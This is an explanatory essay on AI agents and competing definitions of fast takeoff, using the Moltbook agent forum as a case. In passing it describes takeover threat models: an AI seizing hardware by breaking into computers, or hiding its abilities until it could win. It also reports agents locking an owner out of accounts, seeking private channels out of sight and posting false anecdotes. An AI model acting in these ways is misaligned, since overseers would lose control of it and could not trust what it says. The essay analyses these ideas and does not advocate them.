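# Could AI agents bring about a fast takeoff? Talking, acting and the speed of AI progress

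## What AI agents are, and how talking differs from acting

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so a computer carries out what the model writes instead of only displaying it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that "they can act".

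The difference between talking and acting matters to an argument about how fast AI might change the world. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would be too quick for institutions to respond. In early 2026, thousands of AI agents began posting on Moltbook, a public forum built for them. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, reported that longtime AI insiders thought this resembled science-fiction takeoff scenarios. Others replied that agents talking to each other is not a takeoff, because a takeoff needs agents that can do things. To judge that reply, readers need some knowledge of what an agent consists of and what happens inside it when a message arrives.

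### Models, weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It adds one token to the text, then runs again on the longer text. By repeating this, it can write sentences, computer code or anything else made of characters.

The model is a neural network, made of layers of connected simple units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them to reduce the network's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adjusts the weights again, for instance by rewarding good answers and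 penalising bad ones.

The weights usually stay the same after release. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its test of what belongs to a model. The test includes the weights but excludes the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions and any database that the software consults. A conversation therefore doesn't change the model, so the millionth user gets answers from the same weights as the first.

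The context, which is all the text the model reads as it writes, does change from one answer to the next. It can include instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far and the contents of files. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats context as a scarce resource. The network relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. A context of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has a hundred million. Models also recall details less accurately as the context fills up, an effect that engineers call context rot. When a session ends, the context is lost, except for any part that other software has saved.

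### How a loop with tools makes an agent

On its own, a model produces only text. The programmer Simon Willison spent years collecting rival definitions of "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the program around the model can run, such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. Engineers call that program the harness or scaffold.

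For example, a customer might email a shop to ask why it charged them twice. The harness puts the email into the model's context, together with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes a line in a fixed format that names the payment lookup tool and gives the order number. The harness recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. With the payment record in its context, the model writes a second request, for a refund. The harness issues the refund and adds the confirmation to the context. Finally, the model writes a reply, the harness sends it, and the loop stops.

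Anthropic's *Building effective agents* presents two main cases, customer support and programming. In customer support, an agent can issue refunds and update tickets. In programming, it edits code, runs automated tests and uses the results to try again. In both, each pass through the loop gives the agent what the guide calls "ground truth", a fact about the world outside the model that it can use to improve on its last step.

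Without the refund tool, the same model can only write that the shop owes the customer money. As Sun and colleagues put it, "The capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." For the same reason, answers in a chat window are an unreliable guide to what an agent will do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues this by comparing a bare model with an agent on inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, but acknowledges that its reasoning and evidence are preliminary.

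In the rest of this argument, conversing means exchanging text that changes nothing outside the exchange except what the participants have read or stored. Acting means producing output that a program, a person or a machine carries out, so that something outside the exchange changes. Using a tool is not always acting. In the shop example, the payment lookup ran a program but left the shop's records unchanged, whereas the refund moved money.

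### What a conversation between agents can change

When two agents only exchange messages, each message goes into the recipient's context and affects what it writes next. This can improve results even though neither model's weights change. Anthropic describes systems in which a lead agent hands out subtasks to other agents, each of which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The company reports that this arrangement did substantially better than a single agent on complex research tasks.

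Messages can also last beyond the session if the harness saves them. The Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that stores an agent's name, tone and memory in plain text files. At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads its log for that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). A remark logged on Monday can shape what the agent does on Tuesday. By Wednesday the agent no longer reads Monday's log automatically, so the remark carries over only if it has been copied into a more lasting file.

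Shared instructions can affect more agents than private notes, because one edit reaches every agent that follows them. An OpenClaw agent that joins Moltbook fetches and follows a checklist from the forum's server every 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of the forum's instruction files to find six changes over 40 days, and compared their dates with what the agents did. Hard constraints, such as a limit on how often an agent may post, changed behaviour at once, but mild advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. This is evidence of how strongly shared text can steer agents, but not that agents rewrote their own instructions by discussing them, since the files sit on the platform's server.

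Conversation does not change a model's weights. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents on the forum Moltbook barely adapted to the agents they talked with. Their topics did drift, but the drift seemed to come from the underlying model or the first prompt. The forum was only weeks old, and agents with better memories might well influence each other more, though still through their context and notes, not changes to their weights.

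An agent's weights can change, but not through talk alone. An owner can swap one model for another and keep the agent's files. In *Into the mist*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed Moltbook posts about what it is like to move from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5. He also asked what would happen if someone filtered the forum for its best discussions and used them to train future systems. Those discussions would then affect a model's weights, but only after someone had gathered the data, obtained the chips and run the training.

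Two agents in conversation also use computing power without adding to it. An agent with a payment card could perhaps rent more servers, but that would be acting rather than talking.

### Five kinds of effect

An agent's output can have five kinds of effect, which differ in what changes and in who or what changes it.

Sometimes only other agents read what an agent writes. For example, an agent might post on Moltbook that agents should relate to Claude as though it were a god (Clark saw posts of this sort), and other agents might comment. If no tool runs in response and no person notices, the exchange changes only the contexts and logs of the agents involved.

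**Changes to files and online services.** In one of Kantrowitz's examples, an OpenClaw agent can check its owner in for a flight. This changes the airline's database, and the airline will then treat the passenger as checked in. Nothing has moved in the physical world yet, and the whole step runs at the speed of software.

**Research that improves AI itself** also consists of changes to files, at least when the experiments run on computers, but these files make up an AI system. *SIA* (2026) is a small example. It starts from an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and updates both the agent's harness and, through training, the model's weights, while a fixed grading program scores the agent's answers. Unlike a flight check-in, this kind of research produces something that can work on the next round of research.

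An agent can get physical work done by asking people to do it. For example, an agent phones a restaurant to find out whether it is busy, and the person who answers looks around the room. An agent could also pay a courier to carry a parcel or a technician to install a part. Clark asked in February 2026 what would happen when agents begin to post paid tasks for humans. The agent doesn't need a body, but it does need a willing person, and the job takes as long as that person needs to do it.

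**Physical work that machines do.** In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models wrote the weights of a very small neural network, 253 numbers in all, that steers a real tractor. A model received a briefing, the starting weights and measurements of how well they performed. It then proposed new numbers, got feedback, and proposed again. In some sessions every weight started at zero, which gave a controller that never steered at all. (The numbers that changed were the tractor's. The language model's own weights stayed put.)

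An agent can also use a robot as a tool in the ordinary loop. Clark describes Sprout, a humanoid about 3.3 feet tall from the start-up Fauna Robotics, which makes some of its functions available as tools for language-model agents. The model moves such a robot the same way it issues a refund, by writing a line of text in a format that the harness recognises. The differences come after that, because the robot's movement depends on its motors, its battery and any obstacles in its way.

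### Where talk shades into action

Some systems don't fit these definitions neatly. Sun and colleagues discuss a program that calculates credit scores. It has no tools and produces only a number, but bank staff approve or refuse loans based on that number. One early framework from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, allowed for this by letting a human count as the part of an AI system that carries out its output. Under that framework, the score and the clerk's decision together make up the action. If the staff always follow the score, it makes little practical difference that the program itself only produces a number.

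An AI agent that only writes messages can still cause files to change if it posts an instruction and another agent with access to a computer follows it. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied 39,026 posts, and about 18% contained language urging some action, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues' summary. That figure doesn't measure how often other agents complied. The security worry is that compliance could spread. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Kantrowitz that a single flawed instruction can pass through a swarm of agents in seconds.

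*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, with systems that mainly predict, such as image classifiers, at the low end. The distinction between talking and acting is still usable if we apply it to a whole chain of events rather than a single message. We can follow the output from the model to the harness, to another agent, and to a person or a machine, and see whether anything outside the exchange has changed by the end. It then matters how quickly each step happens and whether it needs someone's consent.

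Those links differ enormously in speed. Agents can trade messages and edit files in seconds, while a training run may occupy a data centre for months and a tractor can cross a field only as fast as its machinery allows. Any forecast of a fast takeoff therefore depends heavily on which of these effects it requires: text between agents, changes to files and services, research on AI itself, the work of people, or the work of machines.

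## What "fast takeoff" has meant in forecasting debates

Forecasters measure takeoff in different ways. Some measure how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, while others measure how abruptly the world economy speeds up once AI does much of the work. The leap in ability and the economic speedup can happen years apart, because a laboratory can test a new model on its own computers long before farms and factories use it. So people who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether to call it fast.

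### From an intelligence explosion to a hard takeoff

The idea of a fast takeoff is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His account compares machines with people and describes a mechanism, but it doesn't specify how long the explosion would take. Good did think it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

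In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" once technology produced minds greater than ours. He expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind among the animals, for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Forecasters now call a prediction of when the change will start a timeline. Takeoff speed refers to how long the change lasts, and a person can expect both a late start and a short takeoff.

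By September 1998 Vinge was using "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. His message (Vinge 1998, *Singularity*) gave no durations for either. It put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" at the top of its list of likely outcomes, ahead of no singularity at all. Vinge had been impressed by systems made of many small parts spread over a network, so a hard takeoff could come from such a system rather than from one giant machine.

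Definitions that gave durations came a few years later. In 2001, the glossary of the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defined a hard takeoff as a mind's passage from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence over the course of days or hours". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said a hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours", without obvious precursors, and a soft one would take years.

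Members of the 1998 email list had already argued about whether to measure the speed of minds or the growth of economies. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to test Vinge's claims against growth in world product. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up for most of the past hundred thousand years even though human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. He allowed that the economy might double every two years if computing power kept growing at its usual pace and came to dominate it, but he wasn't sure this would be fast enough to match Vinge's claims.

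Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that economic growth might be the wrong measure, since laboratories could produce new ideas far faster than society could use them. Hanson replied that this had long been true, and that the rate at which people absorb changes had long limited growth. Ten days later, in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) defined "explosive growth" as sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy and asked Yudkowsky to defend it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, began his answer to that definition with the words "I don't know or care about".

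### One project or the whole world

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a long exchange of blog posts. They disagreed about speed, but more deeply about whether a single AI project could outrun the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and that nobody would then be able to control the result. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, each building on the others' inventions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, who followed the exchange as a reader, compares Hanson's picture to the industrial revolution. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, but industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment.

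Hanson has argued that machine intelligence, in the form of emulated human brains, could make the world economy double within months, which is fast in the everyday sense. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how evenly the gains would spread.

Yudkowsky's case for a lone winner rested on feedback. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own methods would either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM", his word for explosive self-improvement. A gradual rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He thought hardware could add to the jump, because hominid brains took around five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into badly defended ones. He also did not think that a large group could make up the gap, since a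 thousand scientists communicating in "low-bandwidth words" would not match one mind that had read everything they had read.

A commenter called Phil objected that Yudkowsky had disclaimed any quantitative model, and so had no grounds for saying that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Phil added that the AI would depend on the human economy for a time, because people would have to make its parts. Yudkowsky answered that he was making only the modest claim that an AI's speed of improvement would probably fall outside the narrow range that people would experience as gradual. This is a fair point if the speed could be anything, but it is weaker if Phil is right about the parts, because waiting for people to make them would tie the AI to a human timescale from the start.

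How fast a takeoff is and whether it is local, meaning concentrated in one project, are separate questions. Hundreds of competing firms could double the world economy in a month without any of them dominating, and one project could pull steadily ahead of everyone else over ten years. Yudkowsky's long 2013 account of the theory has a separate section on "local versus distributed" intelligence explosions.

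### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's output test

The most familiar categories of takeoff speed come from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Takeoff is the period between a system reaching roughly human-level intelligence and becoming strongly superintelligent, which for Bostrom means vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. According to a summary by the forecasting project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

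These bands roughly correspond to how much people could do during the takeoff. If it lasted several decades, governments could pass laws and researchers could test each stronger system before building the next, but if it lasted three days, everyone would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

Other writers use different thresholds. The community wiki entry *AI takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as hard, so a three-month takeoff would be hard by its definition and moderate by Bostrom's. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses a timescale of days or even hours. It is also difficult to say when a takeoff starts, because AI passes human ability in some subjects long before others. AI Impacts says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

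In the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by the growth of world output, which statisticians already track, and so avoided having to date "human level" AI. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) The takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes with no such four-year doubling before it. The test only makes sense if the four years end before the one year begins, because any year in which output doubles also sits inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles, provided that output hasn't been falling.

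Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. Output may also never double in a single year, in which case there is no takeoff to classify.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can therefore be extremely quick. If world output were 100 in 2030, 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035, the takeoff would count as slow, even though output had doubled twice in five years, growth that would take fifty years at the present pace. Christiano argued that AI would change the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would already have transformed it before the most powerful ones arrived. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

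### Yudkowsky against Christiano

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this at the end of 2021, and Alexander's account is the easiest introduction. Christiano's main argument was that before people can build an impressive machine, they can usually build a slightly worse one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be worth a great deal of money. He therefore expected economic output to grow quickly before it grew extremely quickly. British economic history fits this, since even the industrial revolution looks like part of one smooth curve on a chart of national output.

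Yudkowsky doubted that output would give any such warning. A government can take years to approve self-driving cars, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval. An AI with hostile aims might also hide how capable it was until it could win. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until disaster struck, without first reaching 3,000%.

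He also doubted that ability would rise smoothly. No slightly worse atomic bomb destroyed a tenth of a city the year before Hiroshima. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced mathematics and spaceships. In Alexander's rough comparison, if the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so if AI repeated that history, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

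Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could produce a large gain in ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would make the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the curve, but not that it guaranteed a weaker and commercially useful version first.

Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. This is a good answer to the claim that feedback from self-improvement must arrive all at once. He also concedes that the feedback is real, and his argument implies that part of the acceleration will come earlier.

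Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and the other analogies don't settle much either. Yudkowsky could point to Bitcoin and the Go program AlphaGo as sudden arrivals, and Christiano could point to chess programs and ships as gradual ones. The argument about regulation is more useful because it shows a weakness in the output test. Suppose AI improves steadily for ten years while regulators keep most of it off the market. If they then allow it and the economy doubles in a year, Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI had improved steadily.

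### Why some writers prefer "smooth" and "sharp"

Readers tend to assume that a "slow takeoff" takes a long time. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, admits to having made this mistake for years and worries that policymakers will make it too. Raemon proposes saying "smooth" or "sharp" instead, or returning to "soft" and "hard". A smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because when AI improves gradually, each version helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI provides little help until near the end.

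The comments on the post show how little readers agreed on what the old terms meant. One reader recalled describing Christiano's slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but a hundred times faster, which would compress 150 years into 18 months. Another thought Christiano meant something closer to five or ten years. A third said that one person used "slow" to mean more than ten years and another used it to mean more than six months.

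Calling a takeoff "smooth" is also imprecise, because it describes the shape of the progress curve but not how long the takeoff lasts. One commenter imagined that training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations and training a superhuman one takes 10³⁴. Developers might cross that threefold gap in a year just by adding chips. The takeoff would then be smooth but very short, and it might also be a long way off because both figures are so large.

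A few writers have tried to separate the different quantities. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* recommends that powerful AI arrive soon but then develop gradually, arguing that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work people get done between human-level and superhuman AI, rather than by calendar time. If AI made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do what used to be a year's work in about four days. That may be the right measure for a research team, but courts and parliaments could not do a year's work in four days unless they sped up too.

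Several of Raemon's commenters preferred to drop the labels and state a starting point, an end point and the expected time between them. This is clumsier, but it lets two people tell whether they disagree.

### The turn towards automated AI research

Most newer forecasts follow that advice, and the points they choose have moved towards research work. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. The word "could" makes this a measure of ability, so an AI that can do an accountant's job counts even if every accountancy firm refuses to buy it.

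In the 2024 discussion under Raemon's post, one commenter listed several spans of time worth tracking, including the time from AI that triples the research labour available to a company to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, paced its story by how many times faster AI made AI research. Research is a natural thing to track because it is how AI contributes to its own development, and because a company can measure it internally without waiting for economic statistics.

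Forecasters also disagree about how much of the feedback loop lies in software. If better algorithms are enough, a company could go through most of a takeoff with the chips it already owns. The same commenter expected that, if such a takeoff started early, AI would probably become very superhuman before world growth reached even 25% a year. Others think the loop has to include physical industry, with AI automating the factories that make chips and the plants that power them. Some forecasters call this "slow takeoff", though they still expect it to go from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. It would also give outsiders more warning, because they could see the new factories being built.

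For this reason, careful writers now give separate dates for a capability and its physical effects. Some add that people could lose the ability to steer events before growth accelerates, which would make economic output a poor warning sign.

### One scenario under each definition

Suppose that in January 2030 AI matches the best human researchers. By March 2031, 14 months later, it is far superhuman. World output then doubles over the four years to March 2035, and again in the following year.

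| Definition | What it measures | Result for this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | Whether machines beyond human ability design better machines | An explosion, if AI did the designing. No speed given |
| Singularity Institute: hard takeoff | Time from about human ability to superintelligence | Not hard, since 14 months is far more than days or hours |
| Vinge: hard or soft takeoff | Length of the whole transition | Soft |
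| Bostrom, as in AI Impacts | Time from human level to far superhuman | Moderate |
| *AI takeoff* wiki | Time over which ability expands | On the border, since hard covers months and soft covers years |
| Christiano, as in Astral Codex Ten | Order of the four-year and one-year doublings of output | Slow |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky: local or global | Whether one project outruns the rest | Unknown without the number of projects and their lead |
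| Raemon: smooth or sharp | Shape of the rise in ability | Unknown without the path taken during the 14 months |
| Open Philanthropy | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Unknown, and the clock probably stops near the start of the 14 months |

The last row is easy to misread because two forecasters could both say "one year" and mean periods that don't overlap. AI that matches the best researchers can probably do nearly every other cognitive task as well, so a takeoff by Open Philanthropy's definition would be almost over when a takeoff by Bostrom's begins.

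The two measures can vary independently. If the AI had become far superhuman in three days and the economy had behaved exactly as before, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but still slow by Christiano's. If the AI had still taken 14 months, but output had grown at 3% a year until 2040 and then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's measure and fast by Christiano's.

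None of this shows whether institutions could respond in time, which is why most people care about the speed. Fourteen months is a long time for a company deciding whether to pause a training run, but legislation can take much longer. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

How much AI agents would have to do outside a data centre depends on the definition of fast takeoff. They could meet Bostrom's definition inside one, by writing code, running experiments and training their successors on chips already installed. They would be acting, in the sense of changing files and weights, but nothing would need to enter or leave the building except electricity and data. The local takeoff that Yudkowsky feared could also begin there, though an AI that escaped the world's control would need some way to affect the world outside.

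Agents could not meet Christiano's definition there. World output includes crops, houses, surgery and freight as well as software, and software adds to it only when somebody uses or pays for it. For software alone to double world output, the value of what people buy from data centres would have to rise by as much as the whole world economy produces today. So if agents cannot build factories or get anyone else to build them, that is a serious objection to a forecast of explosive economic growth, but not to a forecast that AI will go from human-level to far superhuman in a week.

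## The view that agents talking to each other is not a takeoff

Most of those definitions are older than AI agents. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and within days people were comparing it to a takeoff. Some critics said that humans had staged the most alarming posts. Others argued that agents talking to each other would not be a takeoff even if they had written all the posts themselves.

### From launch to sale

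Matt Schlicht, an American technology entrepreneur, created Moltbook. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, he left all the programming to an AI assistant called Clawd Clawderberg. To join, an owner gave an OpenClaw agent a sign-up link. The agent registered, installed the site's instruction files and added Moltbook to its recurring tasks. The owner confirmed the registration by email and with a post on X. At first, agents visited about every four hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site cut this interval to 30 minutes on 5 February.

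*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and that by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents debated whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete and founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026) reproduced one of the more practical posts, in which an agent described getting remote control of its owner's Android phone, opening Google Maps to check that the connection worked, and then scrolling through TikTok.

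Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Clark compared it to a demonstration by the Wright brothers because it involved tens of thousands of agents, while most earlier experiments had involved tens or hundreds.

Karpathy soon qualified his remark, though TechRadar overstates the change when it says he "reversed course". In his full message, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Welcome to Moltbook*, he agreed that the site was a "dumpster fire" and a security nightmare, and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a coordinated "Skynet". He also acknowledged that he might be overhyping what people could see that day. But he stood by his interest in large networks of agents "in principle", since nobody could easily predict what they would do as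 they grew.

The excitement didn't last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Moltbook a likely fad but praised the agent software behind it, as BTW Media's *OpenAI CEO calls Moltbook a fad but backs AI tech* reported. The number of agents active each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times were inactive by 9 March, when data collection ended. On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying the site and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. The Associated Press, in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026), noted that the companies didn't disclose the price, and that OpenAI had already hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw.

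### Who wrote the posts

Karpathy had been struck by agents discussing how to speak privately. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that the screenshots he quoted were fake, and Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'* relayed MIT Technology Review's finding that a person had written the post about private spaces. But an agent account called eudaemon_0 claimed in a message to Karpathy that it had written the post, and added that its owner could read everything it wrote. Whoever wrote it, the post was good publicity for the encrypted messaging app that the agent was recommending, and Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that the agent's owner had created that app.

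In another famous story, an agent told to save the environment locked its owner out of his accounts and kept posting until a friend unplugged the computer. Alexander didn't believe it, because no other OpenClaw agent had shown nearly that much skill. Mowshowitz guessed it was a joke that had got out of hand. Agents also made false posts that no person had planned. One owner found his agent had published an anecdote about a conversation with him that never happened.

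Some sceptics went further. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of claims about AI, called the conversations "at best interactive fiction". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". A person does have to set up an agent, but the claim is too strong if applied to each post, since a scheduled agent could visit and comment while its owner slept. Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others.

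Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database and use the exposed keys to post as any agent. According to Li, the database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or 88 agents per account. One person could register hundreds of agents with a short program.

Zerhoudi and colleagues appeared to find the opposite. They counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the accounts they counted had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Li also found four Moltbook accounts that had written 32% of the comments in the first part of the data, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This looks very much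 like a bot farm, even if it doesn't show up in the X account data.

### What posting times can reveal

Li also tried to estimate how many agents were running without human prompting. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting an agent by hand will do so at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. If every gap is four hours, the result is 0. If the gaps are one, one, one and 13 hours, the average is still four hours but the standard deviation is six, so the result is 1.5.

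Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had enough posts to classify. Of these, this test classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The autonomous group was therefore about 1,500 accounts, under 3% of the total.

But software can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents still running near the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. These agents were plainly automated. One had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Their measure included comments and Li's didn't, so the tests aren't identical, but the example shows that bursts of activity needn't come from a person typing.

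Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach could also distort the scores. Li says it lasted 44 hours, though the paper dates its start to 31 January in some places and 1 February in others, and only the later date fits that length. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except during the shutdown, so its record contains 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its score would be almost 1.5, which counts as human-influenced. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

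Li had no posts whose true authorship was known, so used the shutdown as a check. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li took as a sign that people had come back first. Elsewhere, Li attributes a rise in regular posting over the following days to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. These explanations contradict each other, and every agent needed its owner to log it in again anyway. Li acknowledges finishing the study in under three weeks with extensive AI assistance, and warns that errors may remain. The percentages describe posting times fairly, but are a weak estimate of who wrote the posts.

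The same paper traced six popular themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. The search was crude, since the word "existence" was enough to count as talk of consciousness, and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The decline in anti-human posts, from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, is more suggestive, as one would expect it if a few people had been pushing them and didn't bother to return. People certainly staged some of the famous posts, but nobody has a good figure for how much of the site people wrote.

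### The argument that talk is not enough

Several people denied that Moltbook would have been a takeoff even if agents had written everything on it. Kantrowitz, writing in Big Technology, said of the comparison with a takeoff, "It wasn't quite that, but perhaps a preview". The blogger Brennan was blunter in *No Moltbook is not the singularity or AGI not even close*, and mocked the belief that letting bots interact freely would lead to an accelerated singularity. Brennan's evidence was mostly the number of cryptocurrency scams among the top posts.

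Vijoy Pandey of Outshift, part of the networking company Cisco, gave a more general reason. According to Sharma, he said the agents had no shared goals and that connecting millions of them does not produce intelligence. Tom Bielecki, quoted by Mowshowitz, called agents taking turns to talk "boring as hell" and said "they need a larger action space".

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument:

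1. A takeoff needs growth in what AI can do, or growth in its effects on the world.
2. Conversation between models with fixed weights supplies neither by itself.
3. So conversation is not a takeoff, however strange it becomes and however many agents join in.

The opening premise fits both Bostrom's definition of takeoff, which is about ability, and Christiano's, which is about economic output. Neither mentions how much AI systems say to each other. Moltbook went from nothing to tens of thousands of posts a day in less than a week, but those figures only measure the number of messages. The premise does need to allow for the ability of a group. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the emerging superintelligence was a network of AIs, so looking for growth in ability only inside each model would be unfair.

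### Can talk make agents more capable?

The claim about ability is strongest for the model itself. Fortune (2026) compared Moltbook with a 2017 experiment at Facebook in which two bots drifted away from ordinary English. Those bots were being trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to its results, so their language changed because the training was changing the bots. Moltbook's agents had no such training between posts.

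The agents' training is a more ordinary explanation for their strange talk. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including science fiction and Reddit, and Moltbook looked like Reddit. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison was amused that the bots kept nudging one another into sounding like robots from old science fiction. A model that can write a convincing robot manifesto on the forum already had that ability before it joined.

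However, an agent with fixed weights may still do better with good notes or a useful tip. A serious objection draws on Hanson's point that human progress sped up without faster brains. Agents' progress might speed up in a similar way with the same weights.

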